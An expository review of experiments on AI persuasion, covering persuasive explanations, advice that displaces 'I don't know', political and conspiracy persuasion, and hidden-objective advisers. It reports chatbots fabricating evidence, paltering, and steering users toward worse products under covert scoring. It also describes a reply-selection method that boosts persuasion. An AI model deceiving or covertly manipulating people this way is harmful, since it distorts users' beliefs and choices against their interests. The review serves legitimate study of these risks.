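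Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, measured decisions instead of beliefs. Their 320 participants used a table of facts about a person to predict either whether a student had passed a course or whether an adult earned more than a certain income. They also saw GPT-4o's prediction, which was right about 70% of the time. One group got no explanation of the prediction, and the other three read one in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style. After each of the 20 decisions, participants learned whether they had been right.

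The researchers had predicted that more persuasive explanations would increase reliance and reduce accuracy, but neither prediction held up. Accuracy was about the same in every group. People followed the AI system's prediction more often when they read a neutral explanation than when they read none, but the increase was borderline for mildly persuasive explanations, and there was no clear increase for extremely persuasive ones. Participants may have found the exaggerated language in the extreme versions hard to believe.

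It may seem odd that people can follow a fairly accurate adviser more often without becoming more accurate. The arithmetic shows how. If the adviser is right 70% of the time and there are two options, then:

change in accuracy = 0.7 × (rise in reliance when the adviser is right) − 0.3 × (rise in reliance when the adviser is wrong)

- Reliance rises by 5 points in both cases: 3.5 − 1.5 = 2 points more accurate
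- Reliance rises by 3 points when the adviser is right and by 7 when it is wrong: 2.1 − 2.1 = 0

A 2-point gain would be hard to detect with 80 people in each group, so the unchanged accuracy doesn't prove that explanations are useless. Marusich and colleagues also split the trials by whether GPT-4o was right. People who saw only the prediction followed it noticeably more often when it was right. With explanations, reliance on wrong predictions rose as much as reliance on right ones, and in some cases more. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, so the result is tentative and worth testing in another study.

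The two experiments are compatible. In the headline study, the explanations introduced new claims that readers couldn't check, while in the prediction study they mostly interpreted a table already on the screen. Participants in the prediction study also got feedback after each decision, so they could learn that GPT-4o was often wrong. The client with the two funds is in a situation closer to that of the headline readers. She gets claims about the firm's record that she can't easily check and may wait years to find out whether the advice was good.

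### Wrong answers replace "I don't know"

Participants in the studies so far had to give a rating or choose an option, but in real life people can also decline to decide. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether an AI system's answer changes how often people do so. In five experiments with 3,132 people in total, participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an animated version of *Momo*. They could leave a question blank or say that they didn't know.

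The researchers chose the details because people rarely write about them online, which makes a language model likely to invent an answer. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time. In the first four experiments, participants in the AI groups could ask for its answer, while in the last, the answer appeared automatically. Some participants gained $0.10 for a right answer, lost $0.10 for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know".

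| Experiment | Money at stake | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI | Right without AI | Right with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 (automatic advice) | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 (automatic advice) | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

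The effect is large and appears in every experiment. In experiment 2, the only one that measured confidence, when no money was at stake, average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 among participants without AI and 75.9 among those with AI. The group without AI said "I don't know" more often, but this explains little of the difference. Even if every "I don't know" came with a confidence of zero, that group's other answers would average only about 36.

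Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible reliance on a good tool, since the advice was nearly always wrong, but the participants had no way of knowing that. Someone whose chatbot usually gets trivia right has a reason to believe its answer to a question about a turtle. The researchers also tried the questions on newer models, including GPT-5.5, which all failed the hardest question but often got the others right. Participants who deferred to one of these models in the same way would therefore have given some right answers.

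Without money at stake, people got 27.5% of the questions right on their own and 9.2% with AI. Because access to the AI system was assigned at random, many people must have abandoned a right answer that they would otherwise have given. That is unusual, because people normally give too little weight to advice. Earlier research cited in the paper found that they typically move only about a third of the way from their own view toward an adviser's.

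Putting money at stake helped a little: participants asked for the AI system's answer less often (4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3 in experiment 3) and got more questions right. But in experiment 3, participants with AI and money at stake still got only 16% of questions right, declined to answer 8% and got the other 76% wrong. At 10 cents a question, they lost an average of about 36 cents over six questions, while participants without AI lost about 3 cents. Stakes this small can't show what people would do with their savings, although the researchers did remind participants of the stakes at every question in experiments 3 and 4.

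The experiments also show that a wrong answer can influence people without a long explanation, since the researchers had told the model to answer briefly. They don't show how people behave when an adviser is usually right, which is the normal case. In experiments that Marcoccia and colleagues summarise, Shaw and Nave (2026) secretly varied the AI system's accuracy. People who consulted it when it was wrong became less accurate and more confident, and this pattern persisted when they were paid for accuracy and when they were under time pressure.

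### A persuader that can reply

In all of these experiments, participants read a fixed text, but in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025) let participants chat with a persuader while answering a ten-question quiz. The persuader was either another participant or the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. A control group took the quiz alone. The researchers preregistered the experiment, meaning they published their plan in advance, and ran it in February 2025 with 1,242 recruits.

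There were three kinds of questions. Some were ordinary trivia, such as whether Ederle was the last name of the first man to swim the English Channel (Gertrude Ederle was the first woman). Others paired a right answer with an invented one, asking, for example, whether the "Shiamesh" or the Incan civilisation lacked a written language. The rest asked about events in the following two weeks, such as the weather in New York. Nobody could look up those answers, and the researchers scored them after the events.

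Claude persuaded quiz takers to choose its assigned answer more often than the human persuaders did, whether that answer was right or wrong. Its arguments for right answers raised quiz takers' accuracy and earnings, and its arguments for wrong answers lowered them. The most accurate quiz takers and the most successful human persuaders earned a £10 bonus, twice the basic payment, which gave both groups a reason to try.

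Quiz takers had also read a warning that their partner might be an AI system and that its input "may or may not be helpful". Wrong arguments still cost them money, so a general warning evidently isn't enough to protect people. The result is stronger than it would be if they had had no reason to suspect the advice.

The comparison with humans is less informative about why Claude did better. Claude could write fluent arguments quickly and knew a lot about the subjects, while the humans were ordinary participants with a few minutes for each question. Professional salespeople might have done better. The experiment also doesn't separate tone from content, so Claude may have been more persuasive because it sounded sure or because it had more to say. The model is now two years old, so the results are a poor guide to the size of the difference with current systems.

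### Does sounding surer make an answer more influential?

*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 304 people that varied tone and content separately. Participants rated 12 factual claims and 12 opinions on a slider from 0% to 100%, before and after reading an AI system's response. Each response had one of two levels of detail and one of three levels of confidence.

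A low-detail response had one key fact and one source, and a high-detail response had at least two of each, plus statistics. This resembles claim density, though the researchers also counted citations. Low-confidence responses hedged ("I believe it might be Rio de Janeiro"), high-confidence responses added phrases such as "undoubtedly", and medium-confidence responses stated the answer without either, as the model did by default.

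The researchers measured belief change in two ways. The first, belief shift, is the distance that someone moves toward the AI system's position:

belief shift = *a* × (belief after − belief before)

Here *a* is 1 if the response supports the claim and −1 if it opposes it. If the response supports the claim, a person who goes from 60 to 80 and a person who goes from 40 to 60 both have a shift of 20. But only the second person crosses the midpoint, and the other measure, belief switch, records this change of sides.

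Plain responses moved people most, with an average shift of 15.6 points, compared with 13.2 for emphatic responses and 10.6 for hedged ones. Plain responses also made people change sides more often than hedged ones did, but emphatic responses had no clear advantage over hedged ones on this measure. More detail increased both the shift and the number of switches. Wu and colleagues found no significant interaction between detail and confidence, so detailed responses in a plain tone were the most persuasive because the two effects added up.

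People who started with a weak opinion moved further. On about 10% of trials, participants misread whether the AI system's response agreed or disagreed with the claim, which accounts for some of the cases in which people moved away from the AI system's position.

The AI system was always right about the factual claims, so the experiment can't show how tone affects trust in a wrong answer. The researchers also excluded ten people who got fewer than half of the factual claims right. Since agreeing with the AI system meant being right, this rule could have removed the people who resisted it most. Excluding ten people out of more than 300 won't have changed the results much, but it can only have made the participants look more persuadable.

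Hedging also weakened influence in other studies. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which users were more likely to check an answer themselves if it contained a phrase such as "I'm not sure". They also cite one by Kim and colleagues in which first-person doubt reduced overreliance on wrong answers. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants were more confident in their own decisions when the AI system's certainty was high, by about a quarter of a point on a scale from 1 to 7. Their confidence differed less between right and wrong advice, by about 0.14 points. Adding an explanation made no difference to their confidence.

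The evidence on emphasis fits less well with the idea that more confidence means more influence. Extremely persuasive explanations did no better than neutral ones in the prediction study by Marusich and colleagues, and the successful framings in Fan and colleagues' study were neutral in tone. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, emphatic responses did worse than plain ones. However, emphatic responses still shifted beliefs more than hedged ones, and their readers said the AI system had influenced them about as much as readers of plain responses did.

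These results fit together if a plain statement from a chatbot already sounds confident. Removing that confidence with a hedge makes a noticeable difference, but adding "undoubtedly" gives the reader no further reason to believe the answer and may sound like a sales pitch. On this view, someone promoting the expensive fund would gain little from a bolder tone and more from a citation. It would also explain why short, plain answers were enough to make people give up "I don't know" in the film experiments. None of the studies tested this idea directly, and they measured different things, from trust in an explanation to changes of opinion.

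Readers pick up some useful signals from an AI system's answers. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants perceived genuine answers as more confident than hallucinations, and hallucinations as more confident than refusals to answer. But an AI system that sometimes refused did not seem more confident when it did answer. Participants missed a useful signal here, because an adviser that declines questions it can't answer deserves more trust on the ones it does answer.

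Hedging reduces overreliance only if the hedges appear mainly on wrong answers. In Wu and colleagues' fact-checking task, every answer was right, so hedging could only weaken good advice. If an AI adviser hedged every recommendation, the client would be less likely to follow its bad advice to buy the expensive fund, but also less likely to follow its good advice to buy the cheap one.

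## Conversations in which an AI argues for a political or factual claim

Experiments on political persuasion can't show whether people ended up with the right view, because questions such as whether Britain should raise a particular tax have no established correct answer. Researchers instead measure how much people's views change, and they can still fact-check the persuader's individual claims. Two large studies of this kind appeared in December 2025, one in *Science* and one in *Nature*.

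### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues studied 19 language models and 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with statements about one of 707 political issues on a scale from 0 to 100. They did this before and after chatting for about nine minutes with a model instructed to argue for one side. The control group had no persuasive conversation.

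Conversation was more persuasive than a fixed text. A 200-word message by GPT-4.5 shifted opinions by 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model shifted them by 3.6 points more. But in the United States, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither interaction nor tailoring to the reader was clearly more persuasive than a generic message. The conflicting results on conversation are harder to explain than the slight difference on tailoring. Hackenburg and colleagues found that personal information about the participant added only 0.4 points, which a smaller experiment would easily miss.

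Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. But two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points. They had different post-training, which is the training a developer gives a model after it has learned from its text collection.

The researchers also developed a post-training method aimed only at persuasion. They trained a second model on more than 56,000 conversations to predict how much each reply would persuade the participant. At every turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the second model picked the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points to the effect of two open-source models. The July 2025 preprint reports that the smaller model's effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, matching that of a much larger commercial model. Many small open-source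 models run on a laptop, so a campaign could use this method without a big laboratory's resources or permission.

The models received eight prompts on how to argue. The most successful prompt, to supply facts and evidence, shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a basic prompt simply to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to the participant's moral values did worse than the basic prompt, as did deep canvassing, a doorstep campaigning technique that relies on open questions and sympathetic listening.

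Fact-checkers and a language model counted the checkable claims in each conversation. The paper calls this measure information density, which is the same as claim density. Each additional claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points. Prompts and extra training that made a model more persuasive usually also made it produce more claims.

It usually made the claims less accurate too. Overall, the checkers rated 81% of claims as accurate. When GPT-4o's prompt asked for facts and evidence, the share fell from 78% to 62%. The researchers also estimated what would happen if somebody combined the most persuasive model, prompt and training. The average shift would be 15.9 points, and the chatbot would make 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% in the average condition:

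- average condition: 5.6 × 0.16 ≈ 0.9 inaccurate claims per conversation
- most persuasive combination: 22.5 × 0.30 ≈ 6.8 inaccurate claims per conversation

The falsehoods appear to be a by-product of the pressure to produce claims. In one condition, the researchers told a model to use fabricated information, which raised the share of inaccurate claims by 2.5 percentage points but did not increase persuasion. The false claims in the other conditions count as honest errors by the definition used here, because nobody asked for them. However, an operator who knows about them and runs the chatbot anyway may be deceiving people by Thomas Carson's looser definition.

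### Voters in three countries

Opinions about a single policy may be easier to change than a preference between presidential candidates. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025), voters talked to a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates in a national election. More than 2,300 Americans took part two months before the 2024 election, and 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles took part before their 2025 elections.

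According to the website The Doctor Will See You Now, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved Harris voters 1.5 points toward Trump. The 3.9-point shift was about four times the effect of political advertisements that researchers tested in 2016 and 2020. In Canada and Poland, the shifts were about ten points.

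Participants also said how they would vote if the election were held that day. Canadians who talked to the pro-Carney chatbot became 5.0 points more likely to choose Mark Carney. The gap between them and those who talked to the pro-Poilievre chatbot was larger, at 8.4 points, presumably because the second chatbot moved some people away from Carney. A figure that compares two groups pushed in opposite directions will look bigger than one that compares a persuaded group with one left alone, which matters when comparing the *Nature* and *Science* results.

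The *Nature* study tested more directly whether facts persuade by instructing some chatbots to avoid facts and evidence. In Canada, the pro-Poilievre chatbot raised his share of the vote by 7.2 points with facts and by 2.5 points without them. But Lin and colleagues found no such difference in vote choice for the other three candidates, Carney and the two in Poland. Tom Stafford points out in *Language models are persuasive* that politeness and evidence were the American chatbots' most frequent strategies, though the researchers had prompted them to make a respectful, argument-based case.

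Some of those facts were out of date. One pro-Harris chatbot told a participant that she supported Medicare for All, a government health insurance plan she had dropped by 2024. In their commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) worry mainly that the chatbots made less accurate claims when they supported right-wing positions. However, the model that scored accuracy gave 0 out of 100 to a paragraph praising Harris's transparency and to one praising Trump's integrity, in both cases partly for bias. A low score can therefore reflect one-sidedness, which is always present in campaign material, as well as factual errors.

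According to a Nature Asia press summary, the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. The experiment therefore differs from a campaign that hides its purpose, but it shows that disclosing that purpose doesn't prevent the effect.

### AI systems against debaters and canvassers

Schoenegger and colleagues had compared Claude only with ordinary participants in a quiz. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with people who persuade professionally or competitively. They ran four preregistered experiments between October 2025 and May 2026 and analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The AI persuaders included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini. For political issues, all of them had the prompt that had worked best in the *Science* study.

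Participants spent a median of 14 minutes messaging a partner about one of ten British policy proposals, without being told whether the partner was a person or an AI system. The control group chatted with ChatGPT about a neutral topic.

| Human persuaders | How the researchers chose them | Shift compared with control | Lead of the AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | UK-representative sample of online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
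| 87 selected laypeople | Best of 1,154 people in a four-round tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | Staff of a UK fundraising firm, with a median of about 10,000 career conversations | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 56 elite debaters | At least semi-finalists in a major international competition, including four world champions | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The debaters picked the ten issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them, practised with real participants and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Even so, no human persuader in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI average. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI system ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders.

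In other respects, the comparison put the human persuaders at a disadvantage. Everyone had to type, and the humans couldn't paste in prepared text or start writing while the other person was replying. A canvasser skilled at reading faces can use little of that skill in a chat window. The persuaders were also strangers to the participants, so they lacked the trust that a friend or a family doctor starts with. The result covers typed conversations between strangers, a large category that includes most exchanges with a chatbot.

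In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, they talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers, or, in the control group, had a conversation about something unrelated. The canvassers' firm had raised money for this charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, people gave 21.3 pence more after talking to Claude and 6.6 pence more after talking to a canvasser, a difference of 14.7 pence (95% interval 11.3 to 18.1). Claude raised the share of people who gave anything by 6 percentage points more than the canvassers did, so much of the difference came from larger gifts. The experiment shows that the effect extends from opinions to actions, at least when the money is a small windfall received minutes earlier.

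### Slowing the AI down

The AI systems wrote replies averaging 294 words and sent them in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. To find out how much these differences mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues ran a second experiment with two new conditions. In one they tried to improve the humans' performance, and in the other they limited the AI.

Forty-three of the debaters came back for eight hours of coaching. They could talk to the AI system that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their conversations had moved the participant, and look up what the AI would have written in their place at any point. Coaching raised their effect by 1.0 point, which was not distinguishable from zero. They still trailed the unrestricted AI systems by 4.1 points.

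In the other condition, the AI systems had to write messages of human length at human speed. A delay took care of the speed. Length was harder, because the models only loosely followed instructions about it. The researchers therefore set a new target every day to bring the running average back to the debaters' level:

target for today = (*E* − *p* × *M*) / (1 − *p*)

*E* is the debaters' average message length, *M* is the model's average so far, and *p* is the share of planned conversations already collected. If the debaters average 50 words and the model has averaged 60 halfway through the experiment, the target for the remaining conversations is (50 − 0.5 × 60) / 0.5 = 40 words, which brings the model's final average to 50.

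The slowed AI systems tied with the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6), and did 4.2 points worse than the unrestricted systems. This is good evidence that the quantity of text matters, since the same models with the same knowledge lost their whole lead over the debaters when they could write less. If anything, the comparison favored the slowed systems, because their conversations averaged 6.4 turns and the debaters' averaged 4.7. The systems therefore wrote roughly 350 words per conversation, compared with the debaters' 280.

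However, the restriction changed both length and speed, so the experiment can't separate their effects. A long, instant reply may persuade because it has more content, or because the reader has less time to think of objections before the next reply.

### Counting claims

An automated system found about 37 checkable claims in each conversation with the unrestricted AI systems and about 12 in each conversation with the slowed ones. Participants also rated the slowed systems lower, most of all on the strength of their arguments and on how much participants felt they had learned, by about 12 points each. Ratings for enjoyment and for feeling understood were only 6 or 7 points lower.

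Hackenburg and colleagues then compared the average number of claims with the average shift in opinion across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. In a linear fit, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in opinion shift between groups (R² = 0.89), and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75% (R² = 0.75). After they took the number of claims into account, no clear difference remained between AI systems and humans.

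With only thirteen averages, the two R² values could easily differ by chance. The number of claims was also not randomly assigned, so persuaders who make many claims may also be better in other ways. But other results point in the same direction. Participants could hardly tell when a partner's claims were false. The share of inaccurate claims correlated at only 0.05 with their sense that the partner had lied or made things up, and inaccurate claims, like accurate ones, made people feel they had learned something.

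The relation between claims and persuasion also explains why coaching had so little effect. Coached debaters made about 1.6 more claims per conversation than before, an increase of more than half. At the *Science* study's rate of 0.3 points per claim, this should have gained them about 0.5 points, too little for the experiment to detect. At the same rate, the slowed AI systems, which made 25 fewer claims, should have lost about 7.5 points, but they lost only 4.2. Each additional claim probably adds less than the one before, as the researchers assumed when they fitted their line on a logarithmic scale.

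The experiments can't show why a larger number of claims persuades people. Each claim may add a little to the effect. A longer list may be more likely to contain the one argument that appeals to a particular reader. Or the reader may take the peripheral route and be impressed by the length of the list.

The 2026 experiments are evidence against a confident tone as the main explanation for the AI systems' advantage. An earlier comparison between a language model and paid human persuaders had attributed part of the model's advantage to maximizers, words such as "absolutely" that express complete conviction. In the 2026 experiments, the AI systems used fewer maximizers than the humans did, and fewer boosters such as "very", but were still more persuasive. They also used fewer hedges, so their style was close to the plain, unhedged statement that moved people most in the experiment by Wu and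 colleagues. But when the researchers adjusted for all three kinds of word, the AI systems' advantage did not shrink. Tone may still affect which of two versions of a message is more persuasive, even if it does not explain why a chatbot is more persuasive than a human debater.

### What remains after a month and after ten

These figures all reflect opinions a few minutes after the conversation. In the two 2025 studies, participants answered again about a month later. In the *Science* study, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

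PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* reports that about a third of the shift in the *Nature* study persisted. That figure compares each person's change after a month with their change right after the conversation. On average, someone who had moved 10 points was still about 3.4 points from where they started. This shows that people who moved tended to stay partly moved, but it doesn't compare the randomly assigned groups. When Lin and colleagues compared those groups, the remaining effect on candidate preference was about a quarter of the original, and the data were also compatible with no effect. They argue, reasonably, that a small effect is hard to detect in a reduced sample. The estimate of one third still deserves less confidence than the immediate results.

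Hackenburg and colleagues waited much longer, contacting everyone from their experiments again in September 2026. From the three experiments on political attitudes, 2,782 people answered, a median of 10 months after their conversations. Among these people, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with an interval from 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, no longer distinguishable from zero.

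About 14% of the AI systems' effect therefore survived, though the interval runs from 3% to 26%. The studies suggest that most of the loss comes early, since an effect that kept shrinking to 40% of its size every month would be down to about 0.01% after ten months. The comparison is rough because the studies used different models and issues.

The 1.9-point effect that remained after most of a year is small, and it came from a conversation far longer and more attentive than most people would give a political campaign. Still, it is surprising that a quarter of an hour with a chatbot had any measurable effect after that long. The lasting effect is also some evidence that participants had not merely told the researchers what they seemed to want to hear. Nobody has tested whether talking to the same chatbot every day would make such effects add up or lead people to stop noticing the arguments.

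The effect on giving did not last. About four and a half months after the fourth experiment, participants received a new £1 bonus, and those who had talked to Claude did not give a detectably larger share of it than the others.

### Does falsehood persuade as well as truth?

Most of the policy proposals in these studies have reasonable arguments on both sides. Defending a false claim is harder, unless invented evidence persuades as well as real evidence. David Rand, an author of both 2025 papers, told Science News for *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that lies are not more compelling than the truth, which leaves open the possibility that they are equally compelling.

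Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, studied 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they felt unsure about and rated its truth from 0 to 100. Only people who gave a rating between 25 and 75 took part. A chatbot then argued for or against the theory. In all but one experiment, its instructions allowed it to invent evidence for either side. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false.

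| Model | Change in belief when promoting the theory | Change in belief when debunking it | False claims when promoting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
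| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | – | 3.6% |

When allowed to invent evidence, most of the models raised belief about as much as they lowered it. One participant put the chance that the government sprays chemtrails to control people's behaviour at 49%, then at 99% after GPT-4o supplied fabricated evidence.

Arguing for the truth had some advantages that don't show up in the averages. In the first experiment, debunking moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, while promotion did so for 7%. In the last experiment, participants wrote mock social media posts before and after the conversation. Debunking cut the share who would publish a post in favour of the theory by 24 points, and promotion raised it by 9 points at most. People seem to be more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately come to believe. However, participants rated the promoting chatbot's arguments as stronger, and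 their trust in AI rose more after talking to it than to the debunking one.

The models that made the most false claims were not the most persuasive. Claude fabricated far less than Grok or Gemini and raised belief at least as much. This was not a controlled comparison, since the models differ in many other ways, but it fits the *Science* study's finding that allowing a model to fabricate did not make it more persuasive.

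#### An instruction to be accurate

In the third experiment, the researchers no longer allowed the AI to invent evidence and instead told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Debunking worked about as well as before, but the effect of promotion fell from 11.9 points to 4.6.

The order worked in two ways. In 14.8% of the conversations the model didn't try to promote the theory, and often ended up arguing against it, which lowered belief by 14.4 points. In the others it did promote the theory, but with only 64% of the earlier effect, or about 7.6 points. The two parts add up to roughly the measured result:

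- conversations that promoted the theory: 0.852 × 7.6 ≈ +6.5
- conversations that did not: 0.148 × (−14.4) ≈ −2.1
- average: 6.5 − 2.1 = +4.4

Costello and colleagues attribute the improvement largely to the conversations in which the model didn't comply. But the effect would have fallen from 11.9 to 7.6 even if the model had always complied, so by this calculation weaker arguments account for more than half of the improvement.

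The number of claims doesn't explain why the arguments were weaker. Across both conditions, the average conversation contained 12.6 checkable claims about the theory before the order and 12.0 after it. A true but loosely relevant fact about aircraft exhaust probably supports the chemtrail theory less well than an invented confession. This suggests that claim density is a better guide to persuasiveness when both sides have plenty of real evidence, as they do on most policy questions. The difference in available evidence may also explain why fabrication helped here and not in the *Science* study. A chatbot can find enough true claims to argue about tax, but not to argue that the government sprays mind-altering chemicals.

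Accurate statements could still mislead. Among the quarter of conversations promoting a theory that scored highest for accuracy, standard GPT-4o raised belief by 11.5 points, and the version instructed to be accurate raised it by 5.1. The chatbot can mention a real government cover-up and leave out everything that separates it from the theory under discussion. A fact-checker would find nothing wrong with any single sentence, but this is paltering, like the adviser's silence about its commission.

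When told to promote a theory and allowed to invent evidence, GPT-5.2 needed no special instruction to argue against the theory, which it did in 62.5% of conversations. It refused in another 15.6%. As a result, its users ended up believing the theory less. The other three recent models mostly followed their prompts. Developers can evidently build a model that behaves like GPT-5.2, but the built-in safeguards of most of the tested models did not produce this behaviour.

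#### Correcting the false belief

The researchers couldn't ethically leave people with new conspiracy beliefs, so they told everyone in the promoting condition that the AI might have used false information. Each participant then talked to a second chatbot, which had the full transcript and rebutted the false claims one by one. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below its starting level. The participant who had become 99% sure about chemtrails was 10% sure afterward.

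Encouragingly, people did not hold on to the new belief, but conditions favoured the correction, which came within minutes and answered the exact claims they had read. Somebody who picks up a false belief from a chatbot at home will rarely get such a correction. The experiment also doesn't show whether the correction would work as well after a month.

### Arguing back

Objecting to an argument seems to protect people from being persuaded by it. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is the better time to exercise. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI chatbot and others that they were talking to a person. In both cases, a language model wrote the replies and always argued against the participant's first opinion.

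People who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, participants said that an AI is harder to persuade than a person, often because they thought it had no real opinion or a fixed one. Tomaino concludes that people see little point in trying to persuade an AI, and that they become more open to the other position when they aren't defending their own.

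This may also explain part of the throughput result. Participants rated the AI systems as 7.5 points more human when the systems were slowed down. If people argue more with a partner who seems human, the slowed systems may have lost some of the 4.2 points because they met more resistance, as well as because they had less room for claims.

Research by Tormala and Lu suggests a different explanation. According to a summary by Stanford University (2025), people were more receptive to messages against their own views when told that an AI had written them, because they thought of AI as better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading anyone. Both explanations could be true, but they suggest different remedies. If people don't argue because they think it pointless, it might help to remind them that objections are for their own benefit. If instead they don't argue because they think an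 AI is impartial, it would help to tell them when it isn't.

Warning people that a chatbot is biased can make it less persuasive. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment with 2,144 Americans in which ChatGPT tried to persuade people who held a mistaken belief about economic policy to accept the consensus among economists. Its persuasive effect was 28% smaller when participants first read a short message saying that the chatbot was biased against their party. In the transcripts, these participants pushed back more. But the chatbot was arguing for the expert view and had instructions not to deceive anyone, so the warning made people less receptive to good information.

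The label "AI" doesn't always affect persuasion. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* reports a study in which debunking worked whether or not people recognised their partner as an AI. The facts may have been strong enough to persuade people under any label, while the outcome of a discussion about exercise times depends more on the participant's willingness to argue.

People also differ in how easily a chatbot persuades them. In the conspiracy experiments, participants who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, and frequent users of AI were harder to persuade. Costello and colleagues found no reliable link between susceptibility and political views, age or religion. Frequent users may have learned from experience that a chatbot can be wrong, or people who are naturally harder to persuade may use chatbots more. The data can't separate these explanations,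 but only the first would be a reason to expect the public to become more resistant with practice.

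## Advisers with a hidden objective and the choices people make

People can discount what a chatbot writes if they know it is arguing for one side, but the client with the two funds asked an open question and assumes that the adviser is trying to help her. In several recent experiments, researchers put people in her position. They give an AI adviser a hidden objective, meaning an aim the person isn't told about, and then record what that person prefers, buys or signs.

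### A points score for bad advice

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people three decisions each. Some chose a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication and an online clothes shop for an imaginary user with a fixed budget. Others chose how to handle low self-esteem, a quarrel with a close friend and criticism at work. Every decision had four options, and the researchers designed one to be the best. The worse fitness trackers, for example, included a suspiciously cheap one with hardly any reviews, one that was over budget and one whose subscription fees would eventually push it over budget. Participants rated the options, talked to an adviser for at least ten turns and then rated the options again.

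GPT-4o played the adviser under three sets of instructions. The neutral adviser had to serve the user's interests. The steering adviser instead scored 100 points if the user ended up favouring one particular worse option, 50 for another worse option and 0 for the best one. The third adviser had the same scoring and a list of manipulation tactics from psychological research, such as guilt trips, charm and diversion.

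| | Neutral | Steering | Steering with tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Switched to a worse option (products)** | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| **Switched to a worse option (emotional problems)** | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| **Switched to the best option (products)** | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| **Switched to the best option (emotional problems)** | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |
| **Called the adviser helpful (products)** | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
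| **Mentioned signs of a hidden motive (products)** | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |

These figures come from the 2025 preprint. Its abstract gives 35.8% instead of 28.3% for the neutral adviser on products, so the size of that effect is a little uncertain. The final version appeared in *PNAS* in September 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports its finding that steering multiplied the odds of preferring the worse option by roughly five to eight. The shift was up to 38 percentage points for products and 20 for emotional problems.

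The neutral adviser was also poor at recommending products. Almost as many people switched to a worse option after talking to it as switched to the best one, even though nobody had told it to mislead them. Sabour and colleagues suggest that biases in the model may be responsible. The experiment therefore compares deliberate steering with ordinary, error-prone advice, the comparison that matters to someone deciding whether to trust a chatbot.

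Most people in every group called their adviser helpful. A company that relied on satisfaction surveys might not notice that its adviser had begun steering customers toward worse products, because the score would fall from 97.5% to 86.8%, which still looks good.

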